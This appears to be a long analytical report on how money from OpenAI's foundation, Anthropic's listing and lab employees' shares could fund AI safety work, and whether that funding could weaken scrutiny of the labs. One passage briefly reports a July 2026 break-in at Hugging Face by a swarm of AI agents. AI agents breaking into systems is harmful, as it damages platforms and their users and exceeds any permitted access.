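The Foundation appears to have reached its $1 billion target early. It approved $1 billion in grants over about eight months and has paid out several hundred million dollars, according to TMTPost's Chinese news brief *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构*. The brief attributes these figures to the tax filing, but that filing covers only 2025, so they must come from another source.

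### How much of this is AI safety

AI resilience is a much wider category than AI safety. In *Resilience in the age of AI*, Zaremba divides it into four areas: preventing engineered pandemics, protecting critical computer systems, the safety of AI models, and AI's effects on young people. He compares the programme to the fire codes, hydrants and fire departments that made fire safer to live with.

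OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba left the company's research side in March to run the programme. He writes that the early OpenAI team thought a good outcome depended mainly on solving alignment, but that he now considers alignment only one part of the problem.

Only the work on model safety is clearly AI safety work. Zaremba's plans for it include independent bodies to evaluate models, public infrastructure to check that companies deploy them safely, and alignment research. Coefficient Giving already funds these kinds of work, so the Foundation could become a second large donor to the same groups.

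Research on how chatbots affect teenagers mostly falls outside AI safety, because it does not concern catastrophic or similarly serious harm from advanced systems. Work on pandemics and cybersecurity is harder to classify, because it protects people from attacks that AI makes easier but also from diseases and hacking that have nothing to do with AI.

A grant to SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, illustrates the difficulty. The Foundation gave its detection team $17.2 million to spot new outbreaks sooner. The team sequences the genetic material in wastewater and nasal swabs, so it can find pathogens that aren't on any list of known threats. It aims to cut the time from sample to usable result from fourteen days to three and to collect swabs in three more cities.

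SecureBio argues that the need is urgent partly because leading AI models now outscore the human experts it has tested. But the system would be just as useful in a natural pandemic, so counting the whole grant as AI safety funding would be hard to justify.

A separate team at SecureBio tests AI models, including OpenAI's, for biological risks. That work is clearly AI safety, but the grant's terms forbid spending any of the money on it. The terms also leave every part of SecureBio free to publish what it likes.

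There is no published list of the Foundation's safety grants, so any total is a rough estimate. If the AI resilience programme's $130 million were split evenly among its four areas, model safety would get about $33 million. The $1 billion in reported approvals exceeds the announced programmes by about $235 million. If all of that also went to AI resilience, the programme would have $365 million, and model safety's equal share would be about $91 million.

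Manifund's estimate of $250 million for 2026 is more than two thirds of even the higher resilience figure, so it looks too high unless Zaremba's team strongly favours model safety or Manifund also counts biosecurity and cybersecurity. A figure between $30 million and $100 million is easier to defend. That would make the Foundation a significant safety donor, though it would still give far less than Coefficient Giving, which has a small fraction of the Foundation's wealth.

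### What could make them give

| | Public Benefit Fund | OpenAI Foundation |
|---|---|---|
| Legal form | LLC that Anthropic owns | Charity that controls OpenAI |
| Duty to give | None | Must serve its charitable purpose; no annual minimum |
| Who decides | Not disclosed at the announcement | A board almost identical to OpenAI's |
| Public record | None required for its grants | Annual tax filing |
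| Money out so far | Too new to have a record | $41 million awarded in 2025; reportedly several hundred million paid in 2026 |

The Foundation is a charity, so it may not give its assets to OpenAI's investors. State attorneys general can go to court if a charity misuses its money. The attorneys general of California and Delaware spent nearly a year in talks with OpenAI before the recapitalisation, and Taylor acknowledges that the company changed its plans as a result.

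The law sets much weaker requirements for how fast the Foundation must give. The New York Times notes that the Foundation is not a private foundation, so the 5% payout rule does not apply. If it did, the Foundation would have to distribute about $8.4 billion a year, more than eight times its March target. Private foundations and their insiders together also generally cannot own more than 20% of a business, so a private foundation would find it hard to hold a stake of this size.

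No comparable duty protects the Fund's intended beneficiaries. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, but Delaware law lets only stockholders with large enough holdings sue the directors for neglecting the public purpose, so a displaced worker or a safety nonprofit cannot sue.

Neither institution is independent of its lab. Anthropic can direct its Fund as it would any other subsidiary. The OpenAI Foundation has formal authority over the company, but the people who would exercise it also run the company. Several of the Foundation's senior staff came from OpenAI, including Zaremba and Anna Makanju, who leads its work with nonprofits. Jacob Trefethen, the head of life sciences, came instead from Coefficient Giving, where he oversaw more than $500 million in grants for science and health.

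Outsiders will find it easier to follow the Foundation's money than the Fund's, because US charities must list their larger grants in their annual tax filings. Anthropic's accounts as a listed company should show the cost of stock that leaves the Fund, but they need not name the recipients. The Foundation's filing for 2025 became public in December 2026. If the next filing follows the same schedule, it will appear in late 2027 and show which safety groups the Foundation paid in 2026 and how much.

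## Early investors who already fund safety work

Some of Anthropic's earliest investors have funded AI safety groups for more than a decade, whereas the OpenAI Foundation has only just begun to and Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund may never do so. These investors' grants have come mostly from older fortunes made in Facebook, Skype and cryptocurrency, but their Anthropic shares now let them give more. They already have advisers and regular recipients, so their shares could fund safety work sooner than those of employees who have yet to choose a charity.

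### Anthropic's first two funding rounds

Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped create Skype, led Anthropic's first large funding round, which raised $124 million in May 2021. Moskovitz and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt also took part, according to MergerLinks' *Jaan Tallinn led a $124m Series A funding round in Anthropic* (2021). Dario Amodei said at the time that Anthropic expected to focus on research in the near term, which suited investors who were in no hurry for revenue.

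The Center for Emerging Risk Research, a grantmaker later called Polaris Ventures, invested in Anthropic's $580 million second round in 2022, according to the EA Forum entry on the company. The size of its holding is not public. The center also gave $15 million to start the Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research on how AI systems can cooperate with each other and with people.

Most of the second round came from FTX, whose charitable fund was then a major new donor to AI safety. Axios' *FTX may be able to repay all customers and creditors* (2024) reports that FTX paid $500 million when Anthropic was worth $3.4 billion. That would have bought roughly 13% to 15% of the company. By February 2024, when a judge let the bankruptcy estate sell, new share issues had reduced the stake to 8% (Blockworks, *FTX can sell its Anthropic stake, judge rules*). A month later the estate agreed to sell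 most of the shares for $884 million, or about $30 each. The largest buyer, a company owned by Abu Dhabi's sovereign wealth fund, paid $500 million for a little over half of them (CoinDesk, 2024). The estate sold the rest later that year for about $450 million, and the proceeds went towards repaying FTX's customers. Anthropic has issued a great deal of stock since 2024. If that cut the stake by a further half to two thirds, the same shares would have been worth between $37 billion and $56 billion at the listing, compared with $112 billion for a full 8% of Anthropic's roughly 16.9 billion shares at the offer price of $83.

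Investors with no particular interest in safety now own far more of Anthropic than the early donors do. Dina (2026) reported in *Anthropic IPO leaves Menlo and Lightspeed with $25bn stakes each* that the two venture capital firms each held about $25 billion of Anthropic stock at the end of the first week of trading. Venture firms must pass most of their gains on to the pension funds, endowments and other investors whose money they manage.

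### The Moskovitz and Tuna stake

Moskovitz and Tuna donated $30 million to OpenAI's nonprofit in 2017, before they invested in Anthropic. Karnofsky, who ran their grantmaking, sat on the nonprofit's board until 2021, but the donation gave them no shares. At Anthropic, Moskovitz became a shareholder and served as a board observer, which let him attend meetings but not vote.

The couple no longer own the Anthropic shares. They transferred the stake to a nonprofit in early 2025, according to a New York Times report from the day of the listing, partly reproduced in *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026). Their spokesman, Mike Levine, said they did not want to profit personally from selling the shares, and declined to name the nonprofit.

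Established news outlets have published only two indications of the stake's value. Coacci (November 2025), in *Meet the millennial Meta cofounder and ex-journalist wife*, put it at $500 million and wrote that the nonprofit would reinvest the returns. A year later, the New York Times described it as worth billions of dollars. Neither outlet gave the number of shares, and the price the couple paid is not public either.

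Bass (2026), a critic of Anthropic, claimed on social media in September that the stake was worth more than $7.7 billion and belonged to Good Ventures, the couple's foundation. No tax filing or established outlet supports either claim. The amount is not absurd, because Anthropic's valuation rose more than twentyfold between March 2025 and the listing. But multiplying $500 million by the rise in valuation ignores dilution and any shares the nonprofit has sold. It also assumes the $500 million reflected the March 2025 price.

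If the nonprofit is a private foundation, as Good Ventures is, its public annual tax return must list the stocks it owns. For a foundation that uses the calendar year, the 2025 return was due by mid-November 2026 at the latest. It would show the holding at the end of 2025, before most of the rise in price. If the nonprofit is a public charity or the sponsor of a donor-advised fund, outsiders may never see the individual holding.

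The transfer is a much firmer commitment than the founders' revocable pledge because the couple cannot take the shares back. Its exact value is unclear, but "billions" means at least $2 billion, which is about five times the gift that Dario Amodei has completed.

### What the stake could add to Coefficient Giving's budget

Moskovitz and Tuna, Coefficient's main funders, gave more than $600 million to all causes in 2025, according to Coacci, and have given more than $4 billion in total. A $2 billion stake could therefore pay for about three years of their giving at the 2025 rate.

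It would also add noticeably to their wealth. Coacci reports that Moskovitz was worth about $10 billion in late 2025 and that the couple had already put another $10 billion into their foundation. The Anthropic shares were then equal to 2.5% of that combined sum of roughly $20 billion. At $2 billion they would equal 10%, and at any higher value they would be among the couple's most important assets.

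Whether Coefficient's budget grows by a similar proportion depends on the nonprofit that holds the shares. The 5% payout rule would require it to grant about $50 million a year for every $1 billion of stock, but only if it is a private foundation. Coefficient also funds global health, animal welfare and scientific research, so any extra money would not necessarily go to AI safety.

Coefficient may be able to spend more before the nonprofit sells any Anthropic shares. Suppose the couple had planned to keep $1 billion of Facebook stock for grants in the 2030s. If they now expect the Anthropic shares to cover those grants, they can sell the Facebook stock and spend the money this year. The lockup on the Anthropic shares would not prevent this.

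This might help explain why, before the listing, Coefficient was on course to more than double its AI safety spending in 2026. But Coefficient has also argued that the work has become more urgent. The added urgency could account for the increase on its own, and no public evidence separates the two explanations.

Because of the transfer, the couple do not gain personally when Anthropic's share price rises, but their charitable budget probably grows. Moskovitz nevertheless wants the company to slow down. He told the New York Times that he and Tuna invested "to promote safety, not racing" and that every company at the frontier should stop racing.

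### Why Jaan Tallinn invested

Amodei approached Tallinn in early 2021, while seeking investors for his new company, according to Forbes.kz's *Как Anthropic сделала одного из своих первых инвесторов миллиардером* (2026), a Russian-language summary of a Forbes article. Tallinn had already invested in DeepMind, which Google bought in 2014. He saw advanced AI as a threat and hoped that owning part of the companies building it would let him steer them towards safety.

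In Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups*, Tallinn said he aimed to "displace money that doesn't care". The argument assumes that a young company will raise about the same amount whoever invests. If a safety-minded investor takes $20 million of a round, indifferent investors get $20 million less of the company, and the founders have an ally when safety conflicts with growth.

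That assumption is most plausible when a company is small and can turn investors away. It is less plausible once the company will take as much money as it can get, because a concerned investor's money then adds to everyone else's and helps the company grow faster. Tallinn's round raised $124 million, while Anthropic's listing raised more than $80 billion, over 600 times as much, from anyone willing to pay.

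By 2023 Tallinn had concluded that the strategy had failed. He had invested more than $100 million in over 100 startups, and he complained about people who worried about AI in private but avoided doing anything about it in public. His position has since hardened, and in early December 2026 he told the BBC that AI training should pause (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic backer Tallinn on AI training*).

Tallinn's disappointment is good evidence that early shareholders gained less influence over the labs than he had hoped, but it does not settle whether Anthropic would have behaved worse with different investors. As a side effect, the investment made a committed safety donor much richer, regardless of how much influence it gave him.

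### What Tallinn gives

Tallinn makes most of his grants through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which he has backed since it began in 2019. The fund asks several advisers to estimate how much good each applicant would do with its first dollars, its next dollars and so on. Software turns those estimates into a proposed division of the money. The fund then publishes recommendations, and Tallinn and the other donors pay the grants.

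In his annual summaries, he reported grants of $44 million in 2023 and $51 million in 2024, mostly for AI safety. He had promised to give each year at least 20,000 times that year's lowest price of ether, a cryptocurrency, so the minimum had no connection to Anthropic. For 2024 it was $42 million.

The figures for 2026 are less clear. Moskovitz's contribution to the fund's main round left $34 million for Tallinn and any other donors to supply. Tallinn also makes grants outside the main round, so his total giving may not have fallen since 2024.

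Tallinn's Anthropic shares could support much more. Forbes reported in November that the company had made him a billionaire, but this gives only a loose minimum for his stake. Assuming the same dilution as for FTX above, an investment of $9 million to $13 million at the price FTX paid would have been worth $1 billion at the listing. Tallinn bought shares a year earlier, presumably at a lower price, so he would have needed to invest even less.

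At Jaan Tallinn's 2024 rate of giving, $1 billion would last nearly 20 years. Forbes counts the shares as part of his personal fortune, so he appears to own them and can keep, sell or donate them once the lockup allows. His record makes a large gift to AI safety more likely than from most billionaires. Estonian World's *Estonian tech pioneer Jaan Tallinn named to the TIME100 Philanthropy list* identifies him as a board member of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI.

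### Donations of shares by staff at other labs

OpenAI's employees can also donate equity, but only when the company opens a donation round. It held rounds in 2021 and 2022, then none until late 2025, shortly after the recapitalisation. The gap frustrated current and former employees who had expected an earlier round, according to HR Grapevine (2025).

These investors had little time to decide in the 2025 round. US rules require a tender offer to stay open for at least 20 business days, but donations have no such minimum, and OpenAI reportedly set a much shorter deadline. The company strongly recommended that participants consult a tax or financial adviser, which some found hard to do in time. Donors who missed the deadline could not be sure when the next round would come.

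The share price was a reason to take part in OpenAI's donation round. Shares were worth about $483 each, 12% more than the roughly $430 staff had received in a sale the month before.

A charity that receives private shares still has to sell them to a buyer OpenAI will accept, which may mean waiting for another company-approved sale. The employee can claim a tax deduction for the year of the gift, but the safety group the employee wants to support may wait much longer for a grant.

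OpenAI's October 2025 share sale shows how much wealth its staff could donate. The Currency's *How a job at OpenAI became the greatest lottery ticket* reports that more than 600 current and former employees sold $6.6 billion of stock. About 75 of them sold the maximum of $30 million each, which together made up about a third of the total. Some employees put their remaining shares into donor-advised funds, an attractive choice for those who had reached the limit and could not sell more in that round.

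There is no public total for what OpenAI's staff donated in any of the three rounds, or for how much went to AI safety. Donations equal to 1% of the October sale would be $66 million, more than Tallinn gave in 2024. But OpenAI's staff have weaker ties to effective altruism than Anthropic's, so a smaller share of their giving will probably go to safety groups.

OpenAI employees have also worried that they could lose their equity if they criticised the company. Under its exit agreements, people who broke a promise not to disparage OpenAI could once lose their vested equity. The company dropped those terms in 2024 after they became public. A former employee who feared losing shares would have had good reason to avoid publicly funding OpenAI's critics.

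Staff at Google DeepMind can donate equity more easily because their stock awards are shares in Alphabet, Google's listed parent company. Once the shares vest, employees can donate them without waiting for a special round, subject to Alphabet's insider trading rules. Google has matched employees' gifts up to $10,000 a year, far less than Anthropic's match. Meta's AI researchers also receive listed stock.

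The value of Alphabet and Meta shares depends heavily on advertising, so these shares are tied less directly to an AI lab than shares in Anthropic or OpenAI. Neither Alphabet nor Meta publishes how much stock its AI researchers donate.

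## The view that the money should be welcomed and prepared for

Coefficient Giving supplies more than half of the field's philanthropic money and wants other donors to join it. Many people at charities and inside Anthropic agree. They point to the field's shortage of funds and its dependence on one donor, and they also argue that there is little time to act and that people who build AI understand the problem better than most donors do.

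### Too little money from too few people

Coefficient Giving made its case in October 2025 partly by comparing AI safety with climate change. Philanthropists gave roughly $9 billion to $15 billion for climate work in 2023, which Coefficient estimated was about 20 times what AI safety received in 2024. If climate giving has stayed the same, it is now only five to eight times the $1.85 billion expected for AI safety in 2026. The comparison also proves little unless the two dangers are of similar size.

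Coefficient cites a survey of experts and skilled forecasters on the size of the danger. They expected the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic to rise fivefold by 2028 if an AI system matched top virologists on certain troubleshooting tests. Frontier models reached some of those abilities within months.

Coefficient also says it can typically point outside donors to grants that are two to five times as cost-effective as the last dollar that Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, spends on AI safety. Good Ventures declines to make some of these grants, such as those to certain conservative groups working on AI policy. In other cases the donor's identity matters, because a right-of-centre think tank gains credibility from right-of-centre money and a group working on European policy gains it from European money.

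Many grantees also limit how much they take from one funder. A group that limits Good Ventures funding to half its budget can accept another dollar from Good Ventures for every dollar it raises elsewhere, so the outside gift works like a one-to-one match. The match doubles the donor's effect only if the Good Ventures dollar would otherwise have done little. If that dollar would have gone to another good safety group, the match mostly shifts money from one group to the other.

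Coefficient gives no calculation for the range, and it advises donors, so it has an interest in the answer. The multiple should also shrink as new donors fill the gaps. Coefficient is more persuasive when it admits that it was slow to see that better AI models had made technical safety research more productive. The smaller AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund was already paying for some of that work.

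Groups also need money well before anyone needs their help. When a swarm of AI agents broke into the developer platform Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI brought in Redwood Research as one of two main outside groups to analyse the breach, according to *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026). Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, told Smith that such expertise clearly would not exist without philanthropy, because governments move slowly and companies should not regulate themselves. Nobody could have built Redwood in the week after the breach, though one success is weak evidence about the average grant.

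### Lab employees as donors

Even Leif Wenar, a Stanford philosopher and severe critic of effective altruism, told Transformer that he would be "very enthusiastic" about Anthropic employees using their money to improve their own industry, which they know better than anyone. Wenar thinks that advisers to wealthy donors often overestimate what they know, and an engineer who funds AI safety depends less on such advisers than one who funds malaria nets. He also warned that staff will struggle to resist competitive pressure unless something holds the whole industry to account.

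An engineer may know exactly how a model fails and still not know which of two think tanks will persuade a legislator.

Some employees have explained why they hold equity despite the conflict of interest. Joe Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy for Anthropic in late 2025 to help design the character of its AI, Claude. In the discussion under his post *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), he accepted that equity gives staff a reason to put commercial success ahead of safety, but he planned to take it anyway and keep the decision under review. His reasons included the amount he could donate and personal ones, such as financial security and perhaps raising children. He guessed that many people with EA values should be glad that some of Anthropic's staff accepted equity, depending on how much those staff donate and where.

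A colleague in the same discussion said they had made a legally binding pledge to donate half their equity and expected to donate most of the rest. They thought giving up the shares would hardly change their incentives, because co-workers with similar priorities hold far more stock that will go to similar causes. This is a reasonable argument for one person keeping their shares, but it also implies that much of the staff shares the incentive and that no individual can remove it.

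### The argument for giving early

If a lot of money is coming, donors who already have cash may do more good by giving it before the new money arrives. Jeff Kaufman, who directs SecureBio's detection team, made this argument in *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?* (2025).

Suppose a donor has $200,000 for a charity that will receive $1 million from other people this year and $10 million next year. If the donor splits the money evenly, the charity gets $1.1 million this year and $10.1 million next year, while giving it all now makes those totals $1.2 million and $10 million. The second $100,000 therefore adds 9% to the charity's budget if given this year, but only 1% if given next year.

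Kaufman regretted not giving more to 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, before Open Philanthropy began funding it. He and his wife had given half since 2014, but in 2025 they acted on the argument by giving 81% and drawing $72,000 from their savings, according to *Donating 80% While It Still Counts* (2026).

In a simple model, every doubling of a field's spending does the same amount of good, so going from $200 million to $400 million helps as much as going from $400 million to $800 million. The value of an extra dollar is then inversely proportional to total spending. If spending will rise from $200 million to $1 billion, a dollar given now does five times as much good as a dollar given later.

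That result is fragile. Each row below changes one assumption:

| What happens by the time the donor gives the later dollar | Value of a dollar now, relative to later |
|---|---|
| Spending rises from 200 to 1,000 | 5 |
| The new money is late, and spending is still 200 | 1 |
| Spending rises to 1,000, but good projects also grow fivefold | 1 |
| Spending rises to 1,000, but the donor's investments triple | 1.7 |
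| Even odds: spending rises to 1,000 or stays at 200 | 1.7 |
| Even odds: spending rises to 1,000 or falls to 100 | 0.9 |

The last row describes the main danger in the advice. If existing donors spend their savings early and the new money never comes, the field will be poorer than before, and any dollar someone saved will be worth much more.

Readers of Kaufman's post raised several of these problems. One pointed out that young, unprofitable companies often fail and that people tend to do things later than they plan. Another had seen few people under 40 give away millions after a windfall. A third calculated that tenfold growth in EA-related funding would require about $9 billion a year, and argued that the largest funders should already have shifted money towards the years when it would do the most good. When a reader asked how quickly the value of extra money falls, Kaufman replied that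 his argument depends less on that rate than on charities making better use of smooth funding than of sudden jumps.

Kaufman was right to expect growth. He cited a prediction market that put Anthropic's listing in June 2027 and a possible valuation of $300 billion. Anthropic listed seven months earlier, at five times that value. AI safety funding also seems to have roughly tripled between 2025 and 2026, so in the model a dollar given in 2025 did about three times as much good as one given this year. However, the largest part of the increase came from Coefficient, and most of the Anthropic employees' shares are still under lockup.

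Spending is now much higher, so it would have to reach about $9 billion a year to give a donor deciding today the same fivefold advantage.

### How quickly to spend

Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* recounts a July 2026 event at which Berger gave advice similar to Kaufman's. He said donors with cash should "probably try to spend faster", because there may be fewer cost-effective gaps later. They can also build the organisations that later donors will need. Rob Reich, a political theorist and critic of large-scale philanthropy, added that Anthropic's staff should give quickly if they really believe that AI will transform the world within a decade or two.

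*Donation timing under uncertainty about AI timelines* turns that belief into a rule for how much to give each year. It assumes that donations stop mattering once AI has transformed the world, and it aims for equal giving every year until then. If investment returns are ignored, a donor who expected the transformation in five years would give 20% of their starting wealth each year. A donor who expected it in 20 years would give 5%, the legal minimum for a private foundation.

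Will MacAskill, one of the founders of effective altruism, accepts that AI may soon transform the world but suggests that a large donor might give only 5% of their budget before the end of 2029 and invest the rest until AI can do the work that charities now need people for. Manifund's *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* recommends giving 30% to 50% by then, mainly because other future donors already hold AI shares. If those shares rise tenfold, a donor who waited will have ten times as much money, but so will the other donors.

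In Manifund's example, $1 billion is half of all funding this year, while the $10 billion it grows into is 1% of a later $1 trillion. The example seems to compare AI safety funding now with giving to every cause later. If a tenth of the later money went to AI safety, the donor's $10 billion would be about 10% of AI safety funding. That is still much less than half, so the argument still holds.

Not all of Anthropic's staff have hurried to donate. Carlsmith's colleague believed that many who sold shares at earlier opportunities used the cash to exercise more options, so that they could donate more later. In *What do we know about AI company employee giving?*, the founder of the nonprofit Evitable urged lab staff to borrow against their equity and give sooner. Someone replied that OpenAI forbids such loans. A borrower would also still owe the money if the shares lost value.

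Early hires have a stronger case for waiting than they do in the model, because the three-to-one match turns each donated share into four. Donors without a match lack this reason to wait, so they are the natural choice to fund the next year or so of work.

### Advice to organisations

Sam Anschell, who works at Coefficient Giving but was writing in a personal capacity, published advice in February 2026 on preparing for the money. He reasoned that if funding for a cause doubles, the next grant may do half as much good. People who take well-paid jobs to donate would then matter less, and experienced staff would matter more. He therefore encouraged people to work on the problems directly, above all by founding organisations or testing projects that could later use large sums well.

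Anschell also told donors to consider political giving. Anthropic matches gifts to ordinary charities, but not to 501(c)(4) nonprofits, which can lobby without the limits charities face. He thought the OpenAI Foundation was unlikely to fund those groups either. The law sets the same limit on everyone's contributions to a candidate's campaign, so a few very rich donors cannot replace many smaller ones.

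Transformer also reported Anschell's advice that organisations should prepare for more press attention and spend more on legal compliance, conflict-of-interest rules and checking whether prospective hires have a history of misconduct. Anschell built on an earlier piece, *The funding conversation we left unfinished*. *The funding conversation we left unfinished* describes how effective altruists had only just begun to discuss the way sudden wealth was changing their community when FTX collapsed in 2022.

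*How not to fundraise from Anthropic staff* is more practical. Its author, who advises wealthy donors, heard from lab employees who each receive up to 20 unsolicited emails a week from charities and wealth managers. The post advises charities to stop sending these emails and to earn good ratings from evaluators the staff already trust. It also recommends a costed plan for growth, with enough managers, a proper finance function and a way to monitor work that the founders can no longer see directly. Many donors want to support groups that could use two or three times as much money next year.

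Charities find it hard to refrain from pitching donors directly because any one of them can gain by doing it. If hundreds do it, each must hire fundraisers just to keep up, and the donors stop listening. *Incoming money integrity and collective action problems* describes this risk and notes that most Anthropic employees would rather choose a fund manager than assess individual charities.

Readers of both posts objected that this advice leaves the money with a small group of gatekeepers. One reader, who had raised money through cold approaches, pointed out that the fundraising post's author runs an advisory firm. Another said the existing AI funds coordinate heavily with each other.

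Some people welcome the money because they expect it to diversify the field. Their argument has a serious problem if Anthropic's staff give through Coefficient, or through funds with a similar approach, because the field will have more money but people with much the same views will decide how to spend it. Berger told the Asterisk audience that he expects new donors to defer to groups like his well under half the time.

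### What funders and charities have done

Coefficient has prepared more visibly than anyone else. Tuna told Stanford PACS that Coefficient directed more than $200 million from other donors in 2025. In July 2026, it gave $1 billion to GiveWell, which funds global health charities. *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell $1 billion* reports that Coefficient has also halved the cost-effectiveness it requires of a grant, a sign that it would rather spend now than wait for better opportunities.

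Coefficient is trying to hire more people to assess AI safety grants. Muehlhauser (2026), in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, expected each new grantmaker to move more than $30 million in the first year, but so few people applied that Coefficient extended the deadline. It also closed an open call for proposals to give staff more time to recruit founders for projects that nobody had proposed. *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* gives examples of these gaps, including AI policy work in neglected countries.

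A reader doubted that a shortage of grantmakers could leave money unspent when five well-known groups could each use another $10 million. Muehlhauser answered that some groups want money from other funders, some extra spending falls below Coefficient's standard, and some groups are waiting for staff to review them. New donors could immediately help the groups that want other funders, without anyone founding a new organization.

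Smaller charities have found it harder to prepare. *Philanthropy needs ambitious projects immediately* called for a wave of new organisations, and its author dropped an earlier view that donors should save and give later. Marcus Abramovitch replied that an organisation cannot start until the money is in its account. Another reader had spoken to about half a dozen founders in global wellbeing, who were short of money and mentioned no new interest from Anthropic staff.

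Abramovitch also offered even odds that Dario Amodei would donate less than $1 billion before June 2027. Amodei has already given away shares that were worth about $400 million in November, or 40% of that amount.

Few groups seem to have followed Anschell's advice on conflicts of interest. In March 2026, Transformer found no published policy from the AI safety groups FAR AI, MIRI or the Center for AI Safety on donations from lab employees. Transformer's publisher, the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, does not currently accept such donations.

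### What would have to be true

Only a small part of the promised money has to reach AI safety for this view to hold. One per cent of the employees' pledges and the match would be about $700 million at the closing price on 23 November, more than the whole field received in 2025. But donors have to give it while it can still affect how companies build the most powerful systems, which means within a few years if Kaufman is right about the risk. At least some donors also have to fund work that Coefficient would not, and the groups they support have to remain willing to criticise the labs.

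The field also has to find enough good projects, and enough people to assess them, to keep up with the money. Doing this well would weaken the case for giving early, because a dollar now is worth more than a dollar later only if spending grows faster than the supply of good projects.

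## The view that the money will weaken scrutiny of the labs

Groups that test AI models, campaign for regulation or report on the labs could soon depend on money from the labs' shares. Critics expect this to weaken scrutiny in several different ways. Donors may choose groups whose work suits their employer. Groups may hold back criticism to avoid offending donors. A charity, or the foundation that funds it, may own shares and lose money when a lab does badly. Reviewers may go easy on people they know. The public may stop believing a group that takes the money, even if its work is sound. Each problem needs a different remedy, and the evidence is much better for some than for others.

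### Donors who fund what they agree with

An Anthropic employee with shares to donate has usually concluded that it is acceptable for a careful company to build frontier AI. People who change their minds may leave. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes one of them, the researcher Jacob Coxon, who quit in September over safety concerns. Those who stay will tend to fund work that fits Anthropic's strategy, and they can do so sincerely.

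Transformer expects the money to favour groups that run evaluations, do alignment research or design practical rules for the industry. It expects little to reach MIRI, Evitable or PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI. Groups that want less regulation would probably get nothing.

*EA as a Moloch nobody chose*, a forum post prompted by Transformer's article, considers what happens if a lab's employees become the main funders of the groups meant to oversee it. "Moloch" is the blogger Scott Alexander's name for a competitive trap in which people's reasonable choices add up to something nobody wanted. For example, thousands of employees could each fund a good evaluator and together leave the lab's harshest critics with almost nothing.

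Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, says Coefficient Giving declined to fund the group "because they serve Anthropic's interests", according to Transformer. Elmore traces the dispute to 2023, when Moskovitz and Tuna still owned their Anthropic shares and Karnofsky, a former chief executive of the grantmaker, was married to Anthropic's president. Coefficient Giving therefore had a conflict of interest, but Elmore is inferring that this was why it declined. A funder might also doubt that public campaigns for a pause will work.

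Elmore also thinks that many effective altruists reject a pause because they would lose their standing with the labs if they supported it. That concern could bias even a funder who owned no shares.

At least one large Anthropic investor, Jaan Tallinn, has supported critics of the labs. Holly Elmore lists the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which he backs, among PauseAI US's funders.

Campaigners are also cheap to support. Elmore put PauseAI US's annual budget at about $440,000. An early Anthropic hire could cover that by donating 1,255 shares, worth $110,000 at the closing price on 23 November, if the group qualifies for the three-to-one match. One dissenter among roughly 2,650 participants could therefore keep a small critic going, which strengthens the reply that Anthropic's donors hold many views. That reply is weaker for expensive work, such as testing frontier models, which needs many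 donors or a very rich one.

### What grantees leave out

Suppose a think tank has drafted a report on Anthropic's safety failures while an Anthropic employee is considering the think tank's grant application. Even if nobody makes a threat, the director can soften the report, delay it or pick another subject without outsiders ever finding out.

Transformer reported an EA Forum commenter's prediction that donors from the AI industry would be "hesitant to bite the hand that feeds them". A group that believes this has a reason to be cautious about criticizing the labs even before any donor complains, and that caution would be very hard to document.

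There is good evidence that critics have not generally gone silent. People in the field loudly criticized Anthropic around the time of its listing, when the prospect of donations was greatest. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who co-founded a standards group, told Nolan that many researchers consider Anthropic the company most likely to get everyone killed. On the day of the listing, more than 100 people protested outside Anthropic's headquarters, and Coxon spoke to them.

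A month earlier Nathan Calvin, who investigates AI companies on behalf of safety advocates, had published nine criticisms of Anthropic. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces the list, which includes the company's decision to abandon unilateral commitments to slow down and a draft bill that would have overridden significant parts of state AI law. Dario Amodei replied publicly, conceding that Anthropic could have handled three of the nine matters better and defending the rest. He added that something would be wrong if a company of Anthropic's size did not face harsh criticism almost every day.

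These cases are weaker evidence about groups that were hoping for a grant. Former employees and campaigners may never have expected money from Anthropic's staff, so they had less to lose. The other people who will decide where the donations go also may not share Amodei's tolerance of criticism.

Employees who want to fund critics have some protection. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, rules out non-disparagement agreements that would stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns. This commitment covers speech, not funding, but OpenAI's staff had no such assurance before 2024.

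Anonymous giving would also help, because a group can't tailor its reports to please a donor it can't identify. But anonymity prevents outsiders from checking how much of a group's money comes from a lab's staff.

### Charities and funders that own the shares

A charity that held 100,000 Anthropic shares would lose about $876,000 if a damaging report cut the price by 10% from its 23 November close. The charity can end this conflict of interest by selling the shares as soon as the lockup allows.

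Donors can reply that a gift to a donor-advised fund is irrevocable, so they no longer profit personally if the shares rise in price. But until the fund's sponsor sells the shares, a higher price still gives the donor more money to direct to favourite causes. The donor also continues to advise on grants, so a group that wants a second grant still has a reason to please the donor.

Another reply is that employees, not Anthropic's management, choose which safety groups to support, and some will give to groups that management dislikes. Anthropic's match of employee donations makes this reply less convincing. On TechCrunch's figures, the company would supply about 70% of all the stock that employees' pledges bring to charity. A group that refuses money from AI companies would have to decide whether to refuse the matching shares too.

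Some critics on the right apply the same argument to the foundations that fund safety groups. In September 2026 Bass called for a congressional investigation into what he called the "Anthropic Network". Bass claims that Good Ventures, which he believes owns the Moskovitz and Tuna stake, is the main funder of a network that includes METR and the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism. In his account, Tarbell's journalism frightens the public about AI, the fear creates demand for regulation, and METR grows by meeting that demand. He argues that the two groups can't assess Anthropic honestly because they can't let it fail.

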